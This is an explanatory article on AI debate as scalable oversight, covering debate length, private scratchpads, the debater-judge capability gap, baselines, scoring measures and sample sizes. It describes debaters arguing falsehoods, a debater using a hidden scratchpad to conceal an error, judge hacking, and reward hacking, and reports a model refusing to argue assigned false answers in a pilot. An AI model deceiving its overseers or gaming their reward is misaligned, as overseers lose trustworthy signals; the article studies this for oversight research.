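# Testing how debate length, private scratchpads and the capability gap affect AI debate

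## What AI debate is and what the three settings change

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot reliably answer alone. Two debaters, usually copies of the same model, argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who picks the winner. Researchers class the method as scalable oversight, which is research on keeping human feedback accurate as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. Whoever sets up a debate must choose its length, whether the debaters may reason privately before they speak, and how much more capable they should be than the judge. How to set each of these is still an open experimental question.

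### The proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, introduced debate as a game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. If one debater wins, the other loses. The verdict serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of what scored well.

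AI debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Where the claim holds, a debater who lies will lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The researchers hope models can learn this strategy through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did.

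In an invented example, two debaters are asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. Debater A answers 37, adding the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 and subtracting the 4 multiples of 24 to avoid counting them twice. Debater B answers 33. The judge vaguely remembers from school that the overlap must be subtracted, sees that A has subtracted something, and leans towards 37. B objects that A has the wrong overlap, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but is not a multiple of 24. A replies that multiplying the two divisors is the standard way to find the overlap. B answers that this works only when the divisors have no common factor, and 4 and 6 share the factor 2. The true overlap is the 8 multiples of 12, so the correct answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

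The judge does not need to know the rule that A and B are arguing about, because checking the number 12 is enough to refute A's answer. The judge votes for B, so B receives a reward of 1 and A receives −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers and arguments like B's more likely. Since A and B are copies of one model, the model learns from both sides of the exchange.

Irving and colleagues imagine the same process applied to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge doesn't know. The debaters narrow their dispute until it depends on a single inference simple enough to check. Irving and colleagues also worry about a judge who already believes the false answer and can't be persuaded by any argument. Many later experimenters use a variant called proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives an answer and another assesses or attacks it. In the example,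 B would then raise the objection about 12 without proposing a different total.

### Training a model and helping a judge

The original proposal uses debate to train a model. After training, the model can simply state its answer, and users need never see a debate. Debate can also be used without training a model, to help a judge make a particular decision. The judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict, which is the end product. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent to argue against it.

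As a decision aid, debate succeeds if it improves verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and found that people's accuracy on questions about little-known technologies rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. As a training method, debate has to improve the model's own answers, and the reward has to stay tied to correctness as the model gets better at earning it. Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, drew this distinction in a late-2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said experimenters had shown that debate could make supervisors more accurate, but the aim was to make the trained models more accurate.

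Direct evidence on training at scale is recent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model as judge. The trained model's solutions reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% for a model trained without a critic. This gain is small, but debate had a more important effect after the peak. The model without a critic kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy fell, and debate largely prevented that decline.

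The two uses can therefore call for different settings. If rebuttals hardly ever change the verdict, they waste the judge's time. They may still be useful in training, because repeated losses to rebuttals can teach a model to avoid claims that a rebuttal would defeat. Conversely, a format that works well with untrained debaters may fail once thousands of rewarded debates have taught them which mistakes the judge makes. Winning by exploiting those mistakes is called judge hacking.

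Most published work uses inference-only experiments, in which researchers prompt models to debate but do not train them on the outcome. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used such experiments as a proxy for training. They acknowledge that the proxy is weak because the theory predicts accurate supervision only for debaters whose training has converged. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, came closer to the training setting by testing whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answer as right or wrong. Training would use that label as the reward, but they did not train any models on it.

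### What it means to beat a baseline

A judge's accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret without knowing how well the judge would have done without it. The simplest comparison is direct answering, where the judge answers the question with no debate or advice. If the judge does better with debate, the debaters have given it something useful. When the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, direct answering can be tested both without the text and with it, and the gap between the two scores is the room for improvement. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that model judges without the text scored 48%, about what guessing between two options yields. Their accuracy rose to 76% with debate, while a judge that read the text scored 92.5%.

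In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, and in their main experiment people took the model's role. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings supply the reward, when the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

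When debate beats consultancy, it shows that having an opponent protects the judge from an advocate who is as likely as not to be arguing for a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues say of their own results that this is a low bar. Debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge worse off than with no help, as happened in their experiment when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself on questions with no hidden text.

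Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model argue for the answer it chose itself. This is closer to how people use AI systems, and it makes for a harder comparison because a capable consultant is usually right. In the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions about hidden texts, so a judge that always believed it would have scored 88% without contributing anything. The judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also doubted some of the right ones. Overall accuracy can hide this tradeoff, and on the same questions it was higher for open consultancy. Beating open consultancy shows that adding an opponent is better than trusting a model that is mostly right, but it is also useful to look separately at the cases where the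 model is wrong.

None of these baselines isolates refutation, the part of debate that the theory relies on. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried to isolate it by adding double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side has seen the other's. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. So in their experiment, much of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare two cases, and less from the debaters answering each other.

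### Hidden texts and real differences in ability

Debate is supposed to help a judge who is less able than the debaters. In 2018 that was hard to arrange because AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues used a debater that "knows more" in place of one that "thinks better". In their experiment, the debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit and revealed one pixel at a time to a classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. Here the debaters can read material that the judge cannot, which is an information gap.

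Most of the early work with language models created an information gap with QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long passages, mainly science-fiction stories and magazine articles. Pang, Parrish and colleagues built it to test reading comprehension (*QuALITY*, 2021). The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the question writers had to read each one in full. To find out which questions needed real reading, the researchers gave five people 45 seconds each with the passage. The hard subset is the half of the questions that most of these readers got wrong but people with unlimited time could answer. On a sample of this subset, readers without a time limit agreed with the official answer 89.1% of the time.

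For debate, experimenters keep the passage from the judge and usually cut the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters quote from the passage, and software marks the genuine quotations. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only the fiction, because nobody can work out the plot of an invented story from general knowledge. However, a judge can sometimes answer correctly without the passage. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note from the AI company, a model judge with neither passage nor arguments was right on 67.2% of two-option questions. With arguments for both options, the untrained judge scored 73.1%. The arguments therefore added about six points, although the score was 23 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

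In a capability gap, the debaters and the judge see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. Elasky and colleagues give a clear example using ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Both models saw the whole puzzle, but the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

An experiment on one kind of gap is poor evidence about the other. A judge who hasn't read the story needs facts from the debaters, so a debate can help by supplying quotations even if the judge weighs arguments badly. A judge who can see the whole puzzle needs help finding a mistake and then has to recognise it as one. The kind of gap also changes what an extra turn does. When the text is hidden, a longer debate gives the judge more evidence as well as more argument, and a gain from length could come from either. Michael and colleagues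 noted that debaters could end up revealing the entire story in an unlimited debate, so they penalised the judge slightly for each further round.

### How each setting could help or harm

A debate's length depends on the number of turns and the number of words per turn. A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn from each. More turns let a debater answer a misleading claim and narrow the dispute, so longer debates can in theory settle harder questions. In the example about multiples, A's appeal to a "standard" rule might have swayed a judge who had just accepted the objection about 12, and B needed another turn to answer that appeal. More turns also give the wrong side more chances to confuse the judge. Model judges tend to favour whoever writes more, which is partly why Khan and colleagues capped their transcripts at 900 words.

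A private scratchpad is text, hidden from the judge and the opponent, in which a debater reasons before speaking. B could use it to list a few common multiples, notice 12, and open with the strongest objection. A could use it to discover that 37 is wrong and then choose the wording least likely to reveal the error. The judge would see a better speech in both cases and could not tell which kind of reasoning produced it. The scratchpad also affects the capability gap, because a model that reasons first is often better at the task.

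Debate is most useful when the capability gap between debaters and judge is moderate, so that the debaters can find errors that the judge could not find but can confirm. If the gap is too small, the judge can count the overlap unaided and learns nothing from B. If it is too large, the judge cannot tell whether 12 is a multiple of 24, so it cannot use B's decisive check and may side with whichever debater sounds more confident.

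Comparing published studies cannot settle these questions, because the studies differ in several settings at once. Khan and colleagues used hidden stories, three rounds and assigned sides, while Elasky and colleagues used visible problems, two rounds after the answer and a critic free to agree. Nobody can trace the difference in their results to one cause without an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the method and holds the rest fixed.

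## Choosing the task, the baselines, the measure and the sample size

An ablation of debate length, private scratchpads or the capability gap compares two sets of verdicts. The comparison is useless if the verdicts had no room to improve or if the answer key is wrong, and a small sample can hide a real effect. Whether these problems arise depends on choices the experimenter makes before the first debate.

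### The task

The task needs answers that someone can check without relying on the judge. For example, hidden tests can check a program, and a grid in ARC-AGI-2 can be compared with the solution. The questions must also be neither too easy for the judge nor too hard for the debaters. If the judge alone is right 97% of the time, a perfect debate can add only three percentage points. If the debaters have no idea of the answer, they can't help the judge find it. A pilot in which the judge and the debater each answer a sample of questions without a debate will reveal either problem.

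The experimenter should then keep or drop the dataset as a whole, rather than keep only the questions that the judge got wrong in the pilot. The judge will have missed some of those by chance and would do better on a second attempt even without a debate, so a comparison with the pilot would make debate look more helpful than it is. A question's difficulty also depends on the wrong option. A random wrong answer, which Kenton and colleagues used instead of the most tempting one, usually makes the judge's choice easier.

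Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they considered were saturated (current models answer almost everything correctly) or unreliably labelled. Besides ARC-AGI-2, they chose CodeContests+, a set of competitive-programming problems with improved tests. They also audited BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 Python tasks, by having language models compare each task's description with its tests. The models flagged a problem in 646 tasks, or 57%. No human checked every flag, but the models found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly.

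One of the flagged tasks is to produce a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so the faulty test caused a sensible verdict to be scored as an error. In an earlier experiment on the unrepaired benchmark, judges seemed to accept 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to the faulty descriptions and tests. They argue that such faults hurt debate more than other formats because a critic benefits from pointing out any failed test, even when the description or test is at fault.

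They also decided against mathematics problems that have only a final number to check. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number through a step it never proved, and the critic didn't object. A judge who noticed the unproven step and rejected the solution would have been marked wrong.

The pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* show that a design can fail even when the answer key is sound. Researchers at New York University wanted a very large gap in expertise, so they recruited five judges with no programming experience. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the true output with the help of one or two models and a search engine. The first pilot used HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. The judges were right in eight of ten debates and in all ten consultancies.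 One judge worked through the function by hand. Another grew suspicious when the consultant defended a false output by citing the "metaphorical" meaning of the code.

For the second pilot, the researchers moved to harder problems and to Claude 3 Opus. The judges were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies. Claude refused to argue for a false answer whenever the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the true side. On hard questions, the debater with the true answer made many mistakes. The researchers abandoned the design, but they do not count the result as evidence against debate. A consultant with a false answer should be able to fool a layman fairly often, because otherwise the experiment contains no deception for an opponent to expose. Consultancy with assigned answers is therefore a useful check on a design, even for an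 experimenter who prefers another baseline. The accuracies mean little, since each pilot used only four questions and both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot came from the same question.

### Assigned and chosen positions

The experimenter must decide whether to assign each model an answer to defend or let it choose. This choice can change a baseline's score by a wide margin while the judge and the arguments stay the same. Let q be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the correct answer, a the chance that the judge believes a correct consultant, and b the chance that the judge believes a wrong one. Then

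accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose the judge believes the consultant 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer by coin toss, q is 0.5 and accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is correct 90% of the time, q is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The judge is equally gullible in both cases, but a debate with 70% accuracy would beat the first baseline by 20 percentage points and fall 4 points short of the second.

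In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues for letting the consultant choose its answer because of how training rewards it. If the best argument for the correct answer convinces the judge more than the best argument for the wrong one, a consultant rewarded for convincing the judge will do best by choosing the correct answer, even if it would rather deceive. Roger adds that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge reacts to arguments erratically. The verdict in any single debate can then be nearly random, but a consultant that has learned which side convinces on average will keep choosing the correct one.

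The weak point is the assumption that truth is more convincing when nobody argues against it. One reply to Roger's essay gives the example of a judge who knows little mathematics and may accept either a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is irrational or an equally plausible proof that it is rational. Only comparing the two would expose the false one. If falsehood is at least as convincing as truth, a deceptive consultant who chooses which answer to defend can argue for the wrong one every time, while a consultant assigned an answer at random argues for the right one half the time. Roger accepts this but notes that anyone who knew the judge was so helpless would do better to toss a coin. He regards how often such cases occur as an empirical question.

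Another reply, by a researcher who had used assigned consultancy, defends assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss. When a judge can score well just by deferring to the model, there is little room for differences between supervision methods to show. With a coin toss, deferring gives only 50% accuracy, so anything above that comes from what the judge learned. The same researcher thinks the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Kenton and colleagues built something close to this, which they call open debate. One debater defends the answer it would have given if asked directly, and its opponent defends the other.

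In an ablation, the rule for deciding which answer each debater defends matters less than using the same rule in every arm. If debaters choose freely, the setting under test can also change which answer they choose. A model with a private scratchpad may choose the correct answer more often, which would raise the judge's accuracy even if the speeches got no better. Elasky and colleagues avoided a similar problem by generating each initial answer once and reusing it in every matching format, so their formats differed only in what the judge read afterwards.

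### Matching the compute

A debate usually uses more computation than a consultancy, because two models write speeches instead of one. A gain over consultancy could therefore come from the additional text rather than from the opposition between the debaters. The obvious control is to give the judge two consultants.

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate on QuALITY with three forms of consultancy, each closer to debate than the last. With a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judge was right 68% of the time. In ensembled consultancy, two consultants argued for different answers, the judge scored them separately, and the experimenters averaged the scores. This raised accuracy to 72%. In double consultancy, the judge read both cases together, and accuracy reached 75%. Debate reached 77%. Hearing a case for each answer therefore added about four points, and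 comparing the cases directly added another three. Refutation added at most two more. It may have added less, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not, so the debaters may also have learned to make better opening arguments.

Elasky and colleagues ran a different control on programming problems. Each of two consultants wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's, so both might give the same answer. On 973 problems, adding the second consultant raised the judge's macro-F1 (a score for verdicts, defined in the next part) from 0.695 to 0.717, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a weaker pair of models on 952 problems, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.638. In this experiment, then, adding a second advocate did not substitute for an independent critic, although they call the test preliminary and did not repeat it on ARC-AGI-2.

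Arnesen and colleagues' control matched the content, since the judge always saw a case for both answers, while Elasky and colleagues' control matched mainly the effort. Longer debates and private scratchpads also make the models write more, so experiments that vary either should record how many tokens each arm generates and include an arm that uses the same number in some other way.

### Scoring the verdicts

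Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, works well when the judge picks between two answers in random order. A judge who always picks the first answer will score about 50%. It works badly in proposer-critic debate, where the judge accepts or rejects a single answer and most answers may be correct. Four counts describe such a judge: correct answers accepted (TP), correct answers rejected (FN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and wrong answers rejected (TN). In these terms,

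accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and wrong answers and gives the two scores equal weight, however rare the wrong answers are:

F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = the average of the two

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth. It runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, through 0, where the verdicts carry no information, to 1:

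MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The share of the performance gap recovered places the result between a floor, which is the judge's score alone, and a ceiling, which is the score the judge could hope to reach with perfect help:

share recovered = (score with debate − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Khan and colleagues used the judge's score with the text as the ceiling, and debate recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 63%, of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. In an experiment with a capability gap, the stronger model's own score on the same verdicts can serve as the ceiling.

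In the invented example below, a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. One judge accepts every answer. The other checks each one, but accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. In the last row, the unaided judge has a macro-F1 of 0.60 and the critic has 0.85.

| | Judge that accepts everything | Judge that checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 80 | 64 |
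| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.48 |
| Share of macro-F1 gap recovered | −62% | 49% |

The useless judge scores slightly higher on accuracy. Its F1 is 0.89 for correct answers but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. Its MCC works out to zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, which would have raised their accuracy wherever most proposals were correct.

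The share recovered has the flaws of the score it is calculated from, so a share based on accuracy would again overrate a judge that accepts everything. It is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. If they are two points apart, a random one-point change in the judge's score moves the share by 50 percentage points. None of these measures accounts for the greater harm that accepting a wrong answer does in training, compared with rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for the error. Publishing the four counts lets readers apply their own weights.

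### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to judging a method by the accuracy of its verdicts at all. They imagine a rule under which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this rule would beat most forms of oversight while providing none. They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference is

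ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive score means that a model is more persuasive when it argues for the correct answer.

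The score does not depend on how often a model lies, so there is no need to choose q for a consultancy baseline. It adds little when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the truthful one. The score is then another way of expressing the judge's confidence in the correct answer.

In a small trial on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the researchers used GPT-4o mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithm with a bounded score equal to twice the difference between p_true and p_false, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and a judge working alone scored 1.24. Consultancies in which the judge could ask questions scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so the judge believed lying consultants nearly as readily as honest ones.

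The measure relies on models lying well when told to, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, and the NYU pilots failed on this point. If the lies are unconvincing, the score will overstate how strongly a method rewards honesty. For the three ablations, the score is most useful when one arm is a consultancy. When every arm is a debate with assigned sides, accuracy gives much the same information and is easier to interpret.

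### How many questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set, so the score from any one sample will be somewhat off. The experimenter has to choose enough questions for a real effect to stand out from this sampling error. By convention, the statistical test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detect a real effect of the chosen size at least 80% of the time, which is called 80% power. These two requirements appear in the formulas as 1.96 and 0.84.

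If each arm uses different questions, the number needed per arm to detect a change δ around an accuracy p is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

At 75% accuracy and a change of five points, this gives 7.84 × 0.375 / 0.0025, or about 1,180 questions per arm. Using the same questions in both arms is far cheaper, because only questions on which one arm is right and the other wrong tell the experimenter anything. If d is the share of such questions,

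n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With d at 10%, the experiment needs 7.84 × 0.0975 / 0.0025, or about 310 questions. In such a sample, the new setting would correct about 23 wrong verdicts and make about 8 correct ones wrong. The reduction in sample size depends on d, which the experimenter can estimate from a pilot. If the verdicts differ on 20% of questions, the experiment needs about 620 questions.

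When the dataset has a fixed size, the same reasoning gives the smallest change that the experiment can reliably detect:

δ ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

For the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set and a d of 10%, this is about 8 points. It is about the same for the 128 questions that Kenton and colleagues used for each of their nine tasks. If a setting appears to make no difference on a single task of that size, it could still have an effect of five points.

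Repeated runs can help, since part of the error comes from models answering the same question differently from one run to the next. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In a debate experiment, averaging out the debaters' inconsistency requires rerunning the whole debate. Asking the judge for ten verdicts on one transcript takes less compute, but it averages out only the judge's inconsistency.

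QuALITY has several questions on each story, and a judge who misunderstands the story may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that the true margin of error on DROP, a reading test built in the same way, was three times what the simple formula gave. An experiment with that much overlap would need nine times as many questions to bring the margin down to the formula's figure. On another reading test the correction was only 10%, so it has to be calculated for each dataset. Two debates on the same question with the sides swapped are related in the same way. Underestimating the error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

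Testing three settings also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level among the three tests, which raises the number of questions a paired comparison needs from about 310 to about 410. When *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, applied a similar correction to a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

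These formulas apply to accuracy, which is a simple average over questions. Macro-F1 is not, so Elasky and colleagues used a bootstrap. They resampled the questions with replacement 10,000 times, recalculated the difference between formats each time, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. For the two model pairs in which debate brought no measurable gain, they calculated that they could have reliably detected gains of 0.033 and 0.046. Even with almost a thousand problems, they therefore concluded only that debate had not helped by more than about three to five points.

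## Measuring the gap between debaters and judge before the debate

An experimenter who wants to vary the capability gap needs to measure it, preferably before running any debates. Possible measures are the difference in solve rates, the distance between the models in a general ranking, an Elo rating, and the critic-judge margin, which is how much better the critic is than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The same two models can differ widely on one of these measures and be equal on another.

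### Solve rates, general rankings and Elo

The difference in solve rates is the debater's score minus the judge's when both models answer the same questions directly. This measures how well the judge solves problems, but in a debate it checks answers, and a model can be much better at checking than at solving. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but correctly classified about 76% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers when it saw them without any arguments. Accepting every answer would have scored 62.5%. The difference also depends on the questions. If the puzzles are so hard that neither model solves any, it is zero however unequal the models are.

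Researchers can estimate the gap without new testing by using a general ranking such as Chatbot Arena, which rates models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous replies. However, those votes partly reflect the style of reply people like, and a general rating doesn't measure ability on the specific task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are successive versions of one model, so a general ranking would probably place them close together, but they solved 28.8% and 60.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, respectively.

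Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied them to debate by treating it as a game between the judge and the debaters. If the judge's rating is E_J and the debaters' rating is E_D,

P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_D − E_J) / 400))

If the judge and debaters have equal ratings, the judge wins half the time. If the debaters are rated 400 points higher, the judge wins 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, of the time.

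Judging and debating take different skills, so Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating g, which they took from Chatbot Arena. They assume that the rating in the game depends on g as follows:

- if g ≤ g₁, the game rating stays at a low plateau E₁
- if g₁ < g < g₂, the game rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁)
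- if g ≥ g₂, the game rating stays at a high plateau E₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play the game at all, and one above g₂ plays as well as anyone can, like an adult at noughts and crosses. Two models that are both below g₁ or both above g₂ can therefore differ by hundreds of points in general ability and still be equal in the game.

In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if models of intermediate strength could supervise one another in steps. Using the general ratings in the formula would have given 9%. Ratings from the game itself can also mislead, because a judge who guesses between two answers wins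 half the time and, under the formula, that win rate means equal skill.

Kenton and colleagues used Elo to rate debaters against each other, with the judge deciding each match, and split each rating into one for arguing the correct side and one for arguing the wrong side. These ratings measure how persuasive a debater is, not its distance from the judge. On tasks without a hidden text, they barely differed between debaters. The ranking can also change with the judge. In the 2024 experiments reported in *inference only debate experiments using math problems*, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo as debater, while Llama2-7B favored the larger Llama2-13B. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate in those experiments either.

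### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues recorded enough data in their May 2026 experiment to compare solve rates with the margin between critic and judge. A proposer wrote a program or filled in a grid, and a critic, which was a copy of the same model, decided whether to agree with the answer. Both then gave speeches in two rounds, speaking simultaneously, so neither could respond to a speech until the next round. The judge, a weaker model, then accepted or rejected the proposer's answer. The critic could succeed by agreeing with a correct answer, so neither side had to argue against its own assessment.

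The baseline was open consultancy, in which only the proposer gave speeches, over two rounds. The researchers sampled 1,000 programming problems from CodeContests+ and removed those that timed out, which left 976. The logic problems were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

The gain in the table is the judge's macro-F1 after a debate minus its macro-F1 after open consultancy, in points. The margins are calculated from the counts of right and wrong classifications that Elasky and colleagues published for each critic.

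| Debater / judge | Task | Solve rates | Solve-rate gap | Critic-judge margin | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 8.5 | 19.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 8.7 | −6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 13.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | 31.7 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
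| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | 50.0 | 17.9 | 14.0 |

The first two pairs worked on the same problems and had almost the same solve-rate gap, yet the first gained 14.0 points and the second 1.4. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% intervals are 10.5 to 17.8 points for the first pair and −0.9 to 3.7 for the second. The third pair had a wider gap and gained nothing, while a pair with a gap of 50 points gained as much as one with a gap of 8.5. An experimenter could not have predicted from solve rates which of these pairs debate would help.

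Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge wrongly accepted an answer in 16.0% of all verdicts after consultancy, compared with 8.7% after debate. The rate fell from 18.3% to 8.3% with the Gemini pair and from 27.7% to 18.5% with the Opus pair. Wrongly rejected answers also fell, but by less than two percentage points in each case.

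In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reply to an objection from Julian Michael. He pointed out that consultancy makes judges accept more answers, and that macro-F1 penalizes lopsided verdicts even when the judge is only guessing. Debate could then look better merely because its verdicts were more evenly split. The researchers calculated that a judge guessing at the acceptance rates observed with the larger Qwen pair would score 0.498 at the debate rate and 0.487 at the consultancy rate, so the imbalance explains about one point of debate's 14-point gain in macro-F1. Debate also improved plain accuracy, by 7.6 points with that pair (about half the macro-F1 gain), 10.8 with Gemini and 10.9 with Opus.

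### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues first considered whether debate helps when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, since the critic would then have information the proposer lacked. All five debaters were better at checking: they solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, and as critics they correctly classified between 76% and 91% of the proposer's answers. The two pairs that gained nothing from debate showed the same pattern, so it cannot explain why only some pairs gained.

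They propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The first is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, which is what the critic-judge margin measures. Take the Gemini pair. Out of every 100 answers, the critic agreed with 61.7 correct ones and 8.3 wrong ones, and disagreed with 29.2 wrong ones and 0.8 correct ones. So

F1 for correct answers = 2 × 61.7 / (2 × 61.7 + 8.3 + 0.8) = 0.93

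F1 for wrong answers = 2 × 29.2 / (2 × 29.2 + 8.3 + 0.8) = 0.87

The critic's macro-F1 is 0.90. The judge scored 0.72 when it saw the answer but no speeches, so the gap is about 18 points.

The three pairs that gained had margins of 12 points or more, and the other two had margins near or below zero. Among the three, though, Opus had the smallest margin and the largest gain. The gains follow the margins much more closely when the judge sees only the critic's first speech and the result is compared with the judge alone. They are then 18.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, 17.7 for Gemini, 14.0 for Opus, 2.3 for the smaller Qwen pair and −1.6 for gpt-oss, which is the same order as the margins. Some of this agreement arises because the margin and this gain are both calculated by subtracting the unaided judge's score. If chance made that score too low, both would be too high.

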